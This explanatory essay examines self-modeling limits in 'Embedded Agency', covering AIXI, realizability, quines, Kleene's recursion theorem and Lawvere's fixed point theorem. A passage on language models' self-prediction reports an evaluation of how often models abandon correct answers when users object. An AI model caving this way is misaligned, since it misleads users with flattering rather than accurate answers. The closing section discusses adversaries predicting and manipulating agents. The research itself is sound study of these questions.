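# Diagonalization and the limits of self-modeling in "Embedded Agency"

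## What "Embedded Agency" claims about an agent's model of its world

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Humans are embedded agents, and so is any robot or program that runs on hardware in the world it is trying to change. The standard mathematical theories of rational choice instead describe a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. If an embedded agent had a model of its whole world, the model would have to include the agent, which itself contains the model. Mathematical logic studies loops like this one with diagonal arguments, which apply each item in a list to itself and alter the results to construct something that isn't in the list.

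*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is the best-known statement of the problem. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. They released the text as a sequence of hand-drawn slides with a longer written version, and MIRI presented the sequence in its *November 2018 Newsletter* as the new core introduction to its research on agent foundations. A lightly rewritten paper followed in early 2019, and Demski and Garrabrant revised every version in August 2020. The first release lacked the passages on self-reference. They were added about a week later, on 10 November 2018, when the illustrated chapter *Embedded World-Models* (2018) gained 15 slides. A comment under the chapter describes the new material as covering self-reference and the related problem in game theory. *Updates and additions to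 "Embedded Agency"* (2020) lists only rewording and expansion of the self-reference section.

### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

"Embedded Agency" opens with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and returns pixels. He can hold in his mind, in full, every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she wants to change. She has no function to feed her actions into, since each action is itself a fact about the world. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and it may contain copies of her.

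Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs that could be computing its environment, each of which takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its starting weight. At each step AIXI drops the programs that contradict what it has seen, considers every course of action up to some horizon, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining weights. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the starting weights, though another agent may get more reward in a particular environment.

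AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it, while every environment on its list is computable. This mismatch makes it a natural example of a dualistic agent. The paper version of *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. Demski and Garrabrant worry that AIXI explains rational learning using an agent far larger than the thing it learns about, and nobody knows how to apply that explanation to Emmy. They do not mind that AIXI cannot run, and when they imagine a programmer complaining to a theoretician that an abstract model is intractable, they side with the theoretician.

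One commenter under *Embedded World-Models* thought that nothing carried over from the ideal to real agents. The commenter argued that the ideal rule in theories of this type searches through all practical strategies but is not itself a practical strategy. Any averaging over hypotheses that a real agent can manage already happens inside one of those strategies, so the theory describes only the extra advantage of doing it uncomputably. Another reader replied that nobody can search the full tree of chess moves, yet a search a few moves deep, with a rough evaluation of the positions it reaches, plays decently. This is a fair defence of ideals as a source of methods, but it does less to show that the ideal explains why one shortened search works and another doesn't, which was the commenter's point.

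### Three claims about world-models

From Emmy's situation Demski and Garrabrant draw three conclusions, often within a sentence or two of each other, and the arguments behind them differ.

One argument in "Embedded Agency" is that an agent is too small to hold a fully detailed model of its world. Since the agent is part of the world, the model would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. The paper concludes that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." This inference is open to challenge from quines, which are programs with access to their own complete source code.

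"Embedded Agency" also describes a problem of self-reference that resembles the liar paradox. An agent's model is part of the world it describes, so changing the model can change the world. For example, if a construction crew deliberately builds a road differently from whatever map it reads, no map it reads can be accurate, however much space the mapmaker has.

Finally, "Embedded Agency" claims that an embedded agent cannot count on realizability. A Bayesian agent has a hypothesis space, the set of possible worlds to which it gives positive probability, and it learns by moving probability among them as evidence comes in. Realizability is the assumption that this set includes the true environment. (Game theorists call this a "grain of truth", and it is harder to secure among players who model one another.) Without realizability, according to Demski and Garrabrant, many of the theorems that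 support Bayesian learning no longer apply.

"Embedded Agency" argues that realizability fails for Emmy because she is too small to store even one correct hypothesis about her world. But realizability can fail for an agent of any size. Its designer may have left out the true hypothesis, or the true hypothesis may be harder to compute than any the agent considers, as happens when AIXI has to predict itself. So it is worth working out, separately from the question of size, what an agent loses when the true hypothesis is missing.

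### What a Bayesian keeps

A Bayesian agent still has one guarantee. Each hypothesis is treated as an expert who announces a probability for the next observation, and every forecaster is scored by log loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half and 2 bits when p is one quarter. The Bayesian's own forecast is the average of the experts' forecasts, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each hypothesis.

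Write π(h) for the prior probability of hypothesis h, and h(e) for the probability that h gives to the whole sequence of observations e. The Bayesian's probability for e is a sum with one term per hypothesis, and π(h)·h(e) is one of the terms, so

P(e) ≥ π(h) · h(e).

Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns this into a statement about losses:

loss of the Bayesian ≤ loss of h + log₂(1/π(h)).

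A hypothesis h with a prior of 1/1024 can therefore beat the Bayesian by at most 10 bits in total, no matter how many observations there are. The derivation does not assume that h is true.

Bayes' rule also explains why the loss stops there. h's lead over the Bayesian, in bits, always equals the number of times h's probability has doubled since the start. Ten doublings would take that probability from 1/1024 to 1, after which the Bayesian's forecasts would be the same as h's.

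AIXI's prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised, includes every computable predictor among its experts. A predictor that takes 1,000 bits to write down can beat the mixture by at most about 1,000 bits. AIXI's predictions are at most a fixed amount worse than any given computable predictor's, even in an uncomputable world, so Demski and Garrabrant resist the common remark that AIXI assumes a computable world. The guarantee is only relative, though, and an agent can still predict badly if all its experts do.

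### What goes missing

Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever without converging. They may also be uncalibrated, so that events the agent gives an 80% chance do not happen 80% of the time. Its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily far off, and it may be wrong about hidden variables (quantities it infers but never observes) and about what causes what.

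A single fair coin can produce several of these failures. Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses, "heads with probability 1/3" and "heads with probability 2/3", and starts with even odds between them. Heads is twice as likely under the second hypothesis and tails is twice as likely under the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of "2/3" and each tail halves them. After any number of tosses, those odds are 2^D to 1, where D is the number of heads minus the number of tails. The agent gives "2/3" a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, at D = 5 and about 3% at D = −5.

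With a fair coin, D is a random walk, which moves one step up or down with equal chance and visits every level, including zero, infinitely often. So the agent grows nearly certain of one false hypothesis, drifts back to even odds, grows nearly certain of the other, and never settles. After ten thousand tosses, D is typically on the order of 100 in one direction or the other, so the agent is usually far more confident in a false hypothesis than it was early on.

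With priors of 1/2, the loss bound still guarantees that the agent never falls more than 1 bit behind the better of its two experts. But on a fair coin each expert loses about 1.085 bits per toss on average, while a forecast of 1/2 loses exactly 1. Over ten thousand tosses, the agent ends up roughly 800 bits behind a forecaster who always says 1/2. The agent is also poorly calibrated, because the coin lands heads half the time during the long stretches when the agent puts the chance of heads near 2/3.

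Statisticians have known about the general phenomenon for decades. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior distribution concentrates on a set of parameter values that may have more than one member. The paper also gives an example in which the posterior does not converge.

The obvious repair is to add the missing hypothesis. If the coin is fair, an agent that spreads its prior evenly over every possible bias will settle on one half. But it will fail on a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on, with each run five times as long as the last, because its estimate of the bias will keep swinging between about one sixth and five sixths. That pattern can be added too, but an agent of limited size cannot keep adding patterns forever, so the argument from size has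 some force here.

The guarantees are weaker for actions than for predictions. Demski and Garrabrant cite two optimality results for AIXI. The first is that AIXI gets the maximum expected reward if the environment really is a random draw from Solomonoff's prior. They call this fairly trivial, since it nearly restates AIXI's definition. The second is about a variant that uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This variant becomes optimal in the long run in any environment that a Turing machine with access to random bits could produce. Both proofs assume realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant say they don't know whether AIXI does well without it.

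The loss bound cannot fill the gap because it covers only forecasts of observations the agent received. To choose well, the agent also needs forecasts about the actions it decides against, and if it never tries them, it gets no observations that would correct those forecasts.

### A formal test

None of this proves that AIXI fails when it must also predict its own behaviour. Researchers mostly assumed that it does. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tests that assumption. In a note announcing the paper, Wyeth recalls looking for a solid formal proof and not finding one.

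Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct modification, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts (observations and rewards) it receives. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole record of alternating actions and percepts, so the same programs have to account for both. Realizability then fails, even though this agent has unlimited memory and time, because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis space. No hypothesis therefore describes the process that produces the record. Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantees about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

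Wyeth and Hutter's negative result adapts a theorem from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). The theorem concerns sequences of bits in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. A person would soon predict the even bits correctly, but for some uncomputable choices of the odd bits, the probability that Solomonoff's prior assigns to the correct even bit does not converge to 1. If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are rewards, the sequence records an agent's interaction with about the simplest environment there is, one that returns each action as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter deduce that, for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls towards 0.

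Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem. One of its hypotheses is "the reward copies the action", which has a fixed prior weight, so the loss bound applies to it. For joint AIXI, the bound covers the total loss on the entire record, including actions. If the mixture predicts the odd bits better than chance, its losses on the even bits can grow without limit while its total loss stays within the bound.

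The positive result depends on normalizing Solomonoff's prior. Some programs in the prior stop producing output, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 can add up to less than 1. Normalization rescales them at every step so that they add up to 1. If a computable rule fixes the bits at certain positions, and a program can tell which positions those are, then the probability that the normalized prior assigns to the correct bit at those positions tends to 1, whatever the other bits are. It follows that normalized joint AIXI learns to predict the percepts of every deterministic environment in its class, even if an adversary chooses the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. The question was open for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter thought a similar result unlikely.

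The negative theorem is about prediction and does not prove that joint AIXI behaves badly. The damaging sequences of actions may be ones that joint AIXI would never take. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent learns to act well in reasonable environments.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) identifies a further weakness in joint AIXI, which probably lies outside the class of processes that its own hypotheses cover. The record of its interactions with an environment may therefore lie outside that class too. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor with access to a reflective oracle does learn partial patterns of this kind, including patterns that involve chance. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. In July 2026, AIXI Labs, a safety organisation built around AIXI and its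 variants, published a list of open questions that still included how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

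## Whether a part of the world can contain a model of the whole

Joint AIXI has unlimited memory, so lack of room cannot explain its failures. Emmy has limited memory, so Demski and Garrabrant's argument from size could mean either that an exact model of her world would be too large for her memory or that the model would have to contain itself.

### What counting rules out

The argument about room is strongest as a counting argument. Suppose the world has n bits of state, and so 2^n possible states, while the agent's memory has m bits, with m smaller than n. The memory has only 2^m possible contents, too few for each state of the world to have its own. With 3 bits of memory and a 5-bit world, 8 possible contents have to cover 32 states, an average of four states each. The agent cannot tell states that share the same contents apart by consulting its memory.

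If the memory is itself part of the world, the n − m bits outside it can vary while its contents stay the same. Breuer's theorem, from the 1990s, is a general version of this argument in physics. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), the theorem implies that for any observer inside a larger system, at least two states of the whole are indistinguishable. In classical physics, the reason is that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole.

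No embedded agent can keep a separate entry in memory for every possible state of its world. For a world of only 300 bits, that would take about 2 × 10^90 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nor can an agent's memory track the exact state of the world in every case.

But the agent lives in only one world, and its model of that world could be a program that generates the world's history instead of a list of every state. For example, a world might consist of a million cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from the current states of its neighbours. Listing a thousand steps of its history would take a billion bits. If the world began with a single cell switched on, a program of a few thousand bits could generate the entire history from the rule and the starting pattern. An agent made of a hundred thousand cells would have room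 for that program.

Most conceivable worlds do not allow such savings. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand states of an n-bit world have a description that saves more than 10 bits. Whether our world is an exception is a question for physics. Its laws seem to be short, but its initial conditions might take many bits to describe, and if some events are truly random, a short program could at best give their probabilities.

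### How a program can contain its own text

The other worry is a regress, since the model includes the agent and the agent includes the model. People who try to write a program that prints its own text run into the same problem. They start with a command that prints the first line, then need another command to print that one, and so on, so the text never ends.

Yet such programs exist. Douglas Hofstadter named them quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Here is one in Python, adapted from *Universality and quines*:

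```
t = ['print("t =", t)', 'for line in t: print(line)']
print("t =", t)
for line in t: print(line)
```

The first line stores the text of the other two in a list called t. The second line prints "t =" and then the list, quotation marks included, which reproduces the first line. The third line prints the items of the list without their quotation marks, which reproduces the second and third lines. The program prints the stored text twice, first as a list and then as lines of code. It can rebuild the first line from the list, so it doesn't have to store a complete copy of itself.

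In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene published his second recursion theorem, which implies that any program can be written so that it can compute with its own full source code. More exactly, for any program P that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some data, there is a program E that, given any data d, does exactly what P would do with E's text and d.

The proof uses the same trick as a quine. For any program text x, let s(x) be the text of a program that takes data d and runs x on the pair (x, d). Let G be a program that takes a text x and data d and runs P on the pair (s(x), d). Now choose E = s(G). Given d, E runs G on (G, d), and G then runs P on (s(G), d). Since s(G) is E, P receives E's own text. We can build E without knowing its text in advance because G depends only on P and s, which are both available before E is. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness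 and Fixed Points* remarks that building a self-reproducing machine might seem to require knowing the machine in advance.

*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) applies the theorem to construct a program that recognizes its own text. This ability could be useful to an agent whose world contains copies of it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same theorem to derive John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a machine that constructs a copy of itself from a description.

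Demski and Garrabrant use quining themselves. In their chapter on decision theory, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. They write the agent and its universe as two short programs that can each refer to the other's source code. The agent therefore has room for an exact description of a universe that contains it. It can still mistakenly take the $5, because it may find a valid but misleading proof that taking the $10 would earn it nothing.

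Researchers who study whether our universe could be a simulation disagree about the same regress. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that no computer can exactly simulate the universe it belongs to, because each simulated computer would also have to simulate the universe, without end. Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, concludes the opposite. He assumes the physical Church–Turing thesis, roughly that a computer can simulate any physical process, and uses Kleene's theorem to prove that we might be in a simulation that we ourselves are running.

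The regress seems less of a problem if each simulation runs more slowly than the world around it. If each runs a thousand times more slowly, then after the computer has run for a million seconds, the simulated computer has run for a thousand, and the computer inside that one for a single second. At any moment, only a few levels have started. However, Kleene's theorem concerns computers with unlimited memory, so it can show that self-simulation involves no contradiction, but not that a small computer could do it.

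### Nesov's objection

In an online discussion, Vladimir Nesov, whose work on decision theory Demski and Garrabrant cite, used quines to argue against the size claim. The post under discussion had given the regress as a reason why an agent's model of its world cannot be exact. Nesov replied that this sounded like an argument that quines do not exist. The poster admitted to having mixed up several problems and reworded the argument, but still ruled out an exact model because whatever is inside the world is "thus smaller" than it. Nesov thought this repeated the error.

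He argued that a part need not be smaller than the whole if size means the length of a description. Programs of very different lengths can behave in exactly the same way, and each is an exact description of that behaviour. Suppose A and A′ are two such programs, and A is much longer. The world can be written as W(A′), a program that contains A′. A′ cannot contain the text of W(A′), which is longer than A′, but A can, so an agent that thinks of itself as A can hold an exact description of its world. Discovering that A and A′ are equivalent would help the agent see what its actions lead to. This may be hard, because no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, but the difficulty is in reasoning rather than storage.

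The post's author replied by quoting the line about an agent's own head from "Embedded Agency", and said the post was only summarizing that approach in a couple of sentences. Nesov granted that the line makes some sense in context. He thought the words "in every detail" helped there, but he did not see how defining them would be enough to make the argument clear.

Those words can be read as a claim about the agent's physical state. A running computer has registers, memory contents and voltages as well as source code, and a quine reproduces only the code. A memory of m bits has no room for a separate copy of all m bits. The agent could still describe its present state indirectly, as the result of running its code from a known starting state for a given number of steps. But an agent with a camera must also store the recording or a model of the surroundings that produced it, and a noisy recording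 does not compress well. So on the physical reading, the size claim is right about many agents, though an exact model of the agent's program remains possible.

### Wentworth's self-embedded model

Someone has to run an indirect description to get answers from it. John Wentworth's *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* shows the consequences using lazy evaluation, an idea from programming. A lazy list of all the even numbers contains only a rule for producing them, and the computer calculates an entry when a program uses it.

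Wentworth applies the idea to a Turing machine, an idealized computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. This machine also receives input and produces output at every step. A few equations give the probabilities for its next state. For example, the head's next state depends on its previous state, the symbol it has just read and the input, and a square of tape can change only while the head is on it. More equations can describe the rest of the world, where the input comes from. Together the equations cover infinitely many moments and squares of tape, but there are only finitely many of them, so they fit on the tape at the start. They must also describe that starting tape, which contains them, and quining makes this possible. The machine can then calculate probabilities from a model of a world that contains both the machine and the model.

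Some questions put to this model have no answer. In Wentworth's example, the machine outputs "00" until its computation is complete, then "10" for a zero or "11" for a one. He programs it to predict its first output other than "00" and to give the less likely value. The computation may never finish, in which case there is no such output to predict. Even an outside observer with unlimited computing power would conclude that the question is badly posed, so Wentworth attributes the problem to the question and not the model. A question about a particular variable, such as the output at step 1,000, avoids this problem, though the calculation may take a long time.

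Running a self-model may take too long to be useful. Suppose a program predicts its own output by simulating its whole run, and spends at least one step on each step it simulates. If the run takes T steps and the program spends k of them on other work, then T must be at least T + k. No finite T satisfies this when k is 1 or more, so the program never finishes. Some programs can take a shortcut, such as proving from their own code that they always output zero, but an agent cannot count on finding one before it has to act.

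Wentworth concludes that the central problem of self-embedded models is finding algorithms that let an agent answer more questions. He suggests that even learning from evidence could be lazy, with the agent storing raw data and looking it up only when a question depends on it. His conclusion identifies the right problem but may not make it much easier. To choose well, an agent needs to know what its own choices would lead to, and the answer may depend on the very calculation it is carrying out.

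### What a Bayesian means by knowing

Demski and Garrabrant concede much of this. In their section on logical uncertainty, they write that an agent smaller than the world might contain the right model of it, depending on how one defines the terms. The agent might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. In their introduction, however, they say that Emmy cannot store even one valid hypothesis about her world. The two passages are consistent only if storing a hypothesis includes storing its consequences.

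Demski and Garrabrant reply that a Bayesian who knows something also knows everything that follows from it. This property, called logical omniscience, comes from the rules of probability, which require B to be at least as probable as A if A implies B. An agent that is certain of the laws and starting conditions of a deterministic world must therefore be certain of everything that will happen in it. An ideal Bayesian who learned the rules of chess would know immediately whether White can force a win. Real agents are often unsure what their beliefs imply, which Demski and Garrabrant call logical uncertainty.

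An agent needs those implications to learn. If it has stored a hypothesis h but has not computed h(e), the probability h assigns to the observations e, it cannot tell whether they are evidence for or against h. The true hypothesis could stay in its memory indefinitely without gaining credibility.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent can't solve this problem by starting with rough probabilities for mathematical statements and updating them as proofs come in. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability assignment is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis, so realizability fails here too, and the agent's beliefs swing wildly as it learns more true statements.

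The agent also becomes open to a Dutch book, a series of bets that is sure to lose money. If it gives even odds on whether some distant digit of π is odd, anyone who has calculated the digit can take the winning side. Demski and Garrabrant point to logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016. It relies partly on a weaker requirement that considers only bets someone could find by quick computation.

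An embedded agent may have room for an exact description of its world, including itself, but it cannot compute everything that follows from that description. Ordinary Bayesian theory assumes that the agent has already done this.

### Rough self-models in language models

An agent can make do with a rough self-model, and researchers have measured how rough language models' self-models are. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning switched on, to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and asked the model to predict this rate for each school or university subject. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. Models given only a description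 of the situation averaged 0.04, and models that saw the exact test questions averaged 0.24. Little of this accuracy came from self-knowledge, since the same question about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28, and the average of other models' self-predictions scored 0.35. A model's predictions correlated with its own behaviour only 0.02 more than with other models' behaviour. When both were given a model's past record, an outside model also predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did, scoring 0.28 against 0.19, so these errors are unlikely to arise because a model is too small to contain itself.

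Training models to predict their own behaviour has had mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. Later researchers attributed this to a general tendency of models to predict similar models well, since each model is most similar to itself. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models became better at some narrow self-predictions, but the training also changed how they behaved, so each model was partly describing its behaviour before the training.

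## The diagonal argument and what it assumes about an agent

Demski and Garrabrant's argument from self-reference concerns cases where more time or better training would not improve an agent's self-model. Their example is a road whose construction team reads the map and then builds the road to prove the map wrong. If the map shows the road passing north of a lake, for instance, the team builds it to the south, and vice versa. Even a mapmaker who knows exactly how the team would respond to every possible map could not draw one that would be accurate once the team had read it.

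Demski and Garrabrant compare this to the liar paradox, "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. Mapmakers normally avoid this problem because the territory stays the same whatever they draw. For an agent's model, though, "different maps create different worlds". Demski and Garrabrant find the same pattern in rock-paper-scissors, when two players who both want to win can predict each other better than chance. They also bring in the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program.

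"Embedded Agency" never mentions Lawvere's fixed point theorem, which William Lawvere published in 1969 and which unites these arguments. Garrabrant made the connection in a series of exercises and posts on fixed points in November 2018, the same month the slides on self-reference came out. Readers, including Nesov, have made it too. In an interview quoted on the nLab page *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, Lawvere said that his paper had "demystified" Gödel's incompleteness theorem by deriving it from some very simple algebra.

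### Lawvere's theorem

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Let A be a set of agents and Y a set of possible answers. Suppose that φ gives each agent a in A a function φ(a) from A to Y, which we can read as a's predictions about every agent. Suppose also that φ covers everything, so that every function from A to Y is φ(a) for some a. Lawvere's theorem for sets then states that every function f from Y to Y has a fixed point. The proof takes four lines:

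1. Given f, define g(a) = f(φ(a)(a)), which applies f to a's prediction about itself.
2. Since g is a function from A to Y, some agent p has φ(p) = g.
3. Therefore g(p) = f(φ(p)(p)) = f(g(p)).
4. So f returns g(p) unchanged.

The theorem is more often useful in its contrapositive form. If some function from Y to Y has no fixed point, then φ cannot cover every function from A to Y. For example, if Y consists of the answers yes and no, the function that swaps them has no fixed point.

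For example, suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each predict which of the three will raise a hand.

| Predictions by | Ada raises a hand | Ben raises a hand | Cleo raises a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | no | no | yes |
| Cleo | yes | yes | yes |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds their predictions about themselves: yes, no, yes. If each of them does the opposite, the result is no, yes, no. This matches no row, because it differs from Ada's row at Ada, from Ben's at Ben and from Cleo's at Cleo. Ben was still right about Ada, and Cleo about Ben, because the argument guarantees only that each row contains at least one error.

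Counting would have been enough for a table this small, since there are eight possible behaviours and only three rows. But the diagonal argument also works for infinite tables, where counting rows can't show that a behaviour is missing. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, notes that enlarging the table doesn't help, because each new row fails at its own diagonal entry. Higuchi also proves that, for ordinary sets, a complete table exists only if there is exactly one possible answer.

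However, an agent needs a row only for behaviour that actually occurs. The theorem is therefore a problem for an agent only if something in the world behaves as the flipped diagonal specifies, as the construction team does.

### What the same argument makes possible

Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Discussion* (2018) describes the diagonal method as a "weird trick" in which a function receives its own code. For any function f, one can define a function g that takes a piece of code x, runs x on itself, and applies f to the result. Running g on its own code gives g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f. According to the post, Lawvere's theorem yields Cantor's proof that no list contains all the real numbers, the undecidability of the halting problem, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It also yields quines, which Garrabrant sees as a basic reason to think an agent could coherently reason about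 itself.

The same calculation produces both the limits on self-models and the means of building them, depending on whether the table can be complete. With yes-or-no answers it can't, because swapping yes and no has no fixed point. With programs it can, because a single interpreter can run every program. It follows that for any computable way of rewriting programs, some program behaves the same before and after the rewriting. This is a form of Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program compute with its own source code. Lawvere's theorem covers both cases, so it doesn't by itself prove that agents cannot model themselves.

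To apply the impossibility half to an agent, we need four premises:

- The model answers every question about the thing it models.
- Its answers are exact.
- The thing modelled can get the prediction and do the opposite.
- Doing the opposite changes every possible answer, so inversion has no fixed point.

The road example satisfies all four assumptions. The map has to show a route, and it shows exactly one. The team reads the map and always has another route available.

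### Models that sometimes give no answer

A computer program can avoid the contradiction in the diagonal argument by failing to return an answer. Suppose a program H is meant to determine whether any given program halts. We can write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite, running forever if H returns "halts" and stopping if H returns "runs forever", so any answer H returns about D is wrong.

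But H does not have to return an answer for every program. Suppose H runs the program it is given and outputs "halts" if the program stops. This H never gives a wrong answer. Given D, it runs D, which runs H on D, which runs D again, and so on without end. D therefore runs forever, and H never returns an answer about it. If "no answer" counts as a possible result, inversion leaves it unchanged, because D never receives an answer to invert.

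Higuchi states that a computable table that always returns an answer must leave out some of the computable yes-or-no functions that always return an answer. A computable table with gaps, where it never returns an answer, can include all of them, along with the computable functions that have gaps of their own. An agent can therefore have a model that always returns an answer or one that covers everything computable, but not both. The gaps may be tolerable, since it is often possible to prove that a particular program halts.

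Some of the gaps arise without defiant programs like D. The forum post *Prediction feedback is not the same as undecidability* (2026) describes a family of programs that consult no predictor. Each runs some other program on that program's own code, and halts if that program halts. No method can correctly predict whether each program in the family halts, because such a method would solve the halting problem. An agent could therefore have questions that it could not answer with its model, even in a world that never reacted to its predictions.

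An agent with a deadline also cannot simulate itself within its own time limit. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) treats this as an instance of Lawvere's theorem and extends it to any resource-limited device for which simulation has some overhead, such as a circuit of fixed depth. When time runs out, the device has either a guess or no answer.

### Whether the agent can use the prediction

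The construction team can defy the map because it sees the map. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point in their chapter on decision theory about an agent that does the opposite of whatever a predictor tells it. They conclude that either the predictor is inaccurate or it does not share its prediction. The mapmaker could give the team a map with the road north of the lake and correctly predict "south" in a private diary.

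The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish "embedded predictability", which requires a predictor that is part of the universe, from prediction by an observer outside it. Nothing inside the universe can learn the outside observer's predictions unless the observer reveals them. An embedded predictor's predictions are harder to keep secret, because the predictor leaves physical traces and works from information that others may also have.

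Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping a prediction secret may not be enough. He imagined a person who cares more about surprising a predictor than about which option they choose. They know all the information the predictor is using and have time to work out what it implies. If it implies that they will turn left, they work this out and turn right. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. If all of it is true, it implies no prediction that could be kept secret.

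Scriven noted that it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way. He concluded that determinism does not imply predictability, although we might still be able to explain every choice afterwards. One objection is that an onlooker could predict the whole affair. Scriven replied that the person might want to defy the onlooker too, but he acknowledged that someone with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors. If one predicts left and another predicts right, a person who must turn left or right will prove one of them correct.

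*Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, by the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson (1966), pointed out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes a predictor with enough time to finish its calculation and an "avoider" with enough time to duplicate it. But the time each needs depends on how much calculation the other does. Suppose that each has to simulate the other, and that a simulation takes one step more than the calculation it copies. If the avoider uses 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001. The avoider would then need 1,002 to duplicate that calculation, and the predictor would need 1,003. For any avoider there could be a predictor with enough time, and for any predictor there could be such an avoider, but the two can't both finish when paired with each other. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct, and if the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

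Scriven could instead have given the avoider unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. Neither would ever stop, as happens with H and D, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that an endless calculation is possible even in principle. In their view, Scriven's argument shows only that every predictor has some avoider it cannot predict, whereas he wanted a single avoider that no predictor could predict.

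This reply helps less when the predictor is an agent's own self-model. Lewis and Richardson agree that an avoider who hears the prediction in time can defy it. An agent that can read its self-model's result does not have to duplicate the calculation, and doing the opposite might take one more step. For self-prediction, then, the premise depends mostly on whether the agent has any reason to defy itself, and usually it doesn't. A person who expects to take a $10 bill instead of a $5 bill, and then takes it, has correctly predicted their own behaviour.

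But a designer might deliberately build an agent that defies its own predictions about what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant discuss epsilon-exploration, in which an agent takes each action with some small probability to learn what it leads to. This works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. They suggest that a good way to implement it is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

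*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) proposed a similar rule to deal with the misleading proofs that can make an agent take the $5. An agent that has proved it will not take the $10 can derive anything from the assumption that it does, including that it would earn nothing. Nesov's agent spends a fixed number of steps looking for proofs about its own action, and if it finds one, it does the opposite. Such a proof would have a false conclusion, so if the agent's reasoning is sound, it finds none during those steps. The rule delays the agent's predictions about itself without making them false, so the agent can compare its options before it knows which one it will choose.

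### Opponents who model each other

An agent with no reason to defy its own predictions may still face someone else who wants to defy them. *Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025), a forum post subtitled "A (slightly) more rigorous model of paranoia", considers an opponent who can easily predict everything you will do, including how you will react to being predicted. If you try to predict this opponent, it can simulate your attempt, see what you expect, and do something else. The opponent has the same role as the construction team, but it can read your map without being shown it.

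According to habryka, a realistic opponent would have to get information about how you work, use it to predict your behaviour, and find inputs that make you act as it wants. You can make this harder by removing the opponent from your surroundings, acting erratically, or ignoring information channels it can control. One commenter warned that erratic behaviour could backfire against an opponent that already has a complete model of you, and recommended following a fixed protocol. habryka concedes that the all-predicting opponent runs into the limits of computability and that the model only loosely fits reality. For example, it leaves out third parties such as auditors.

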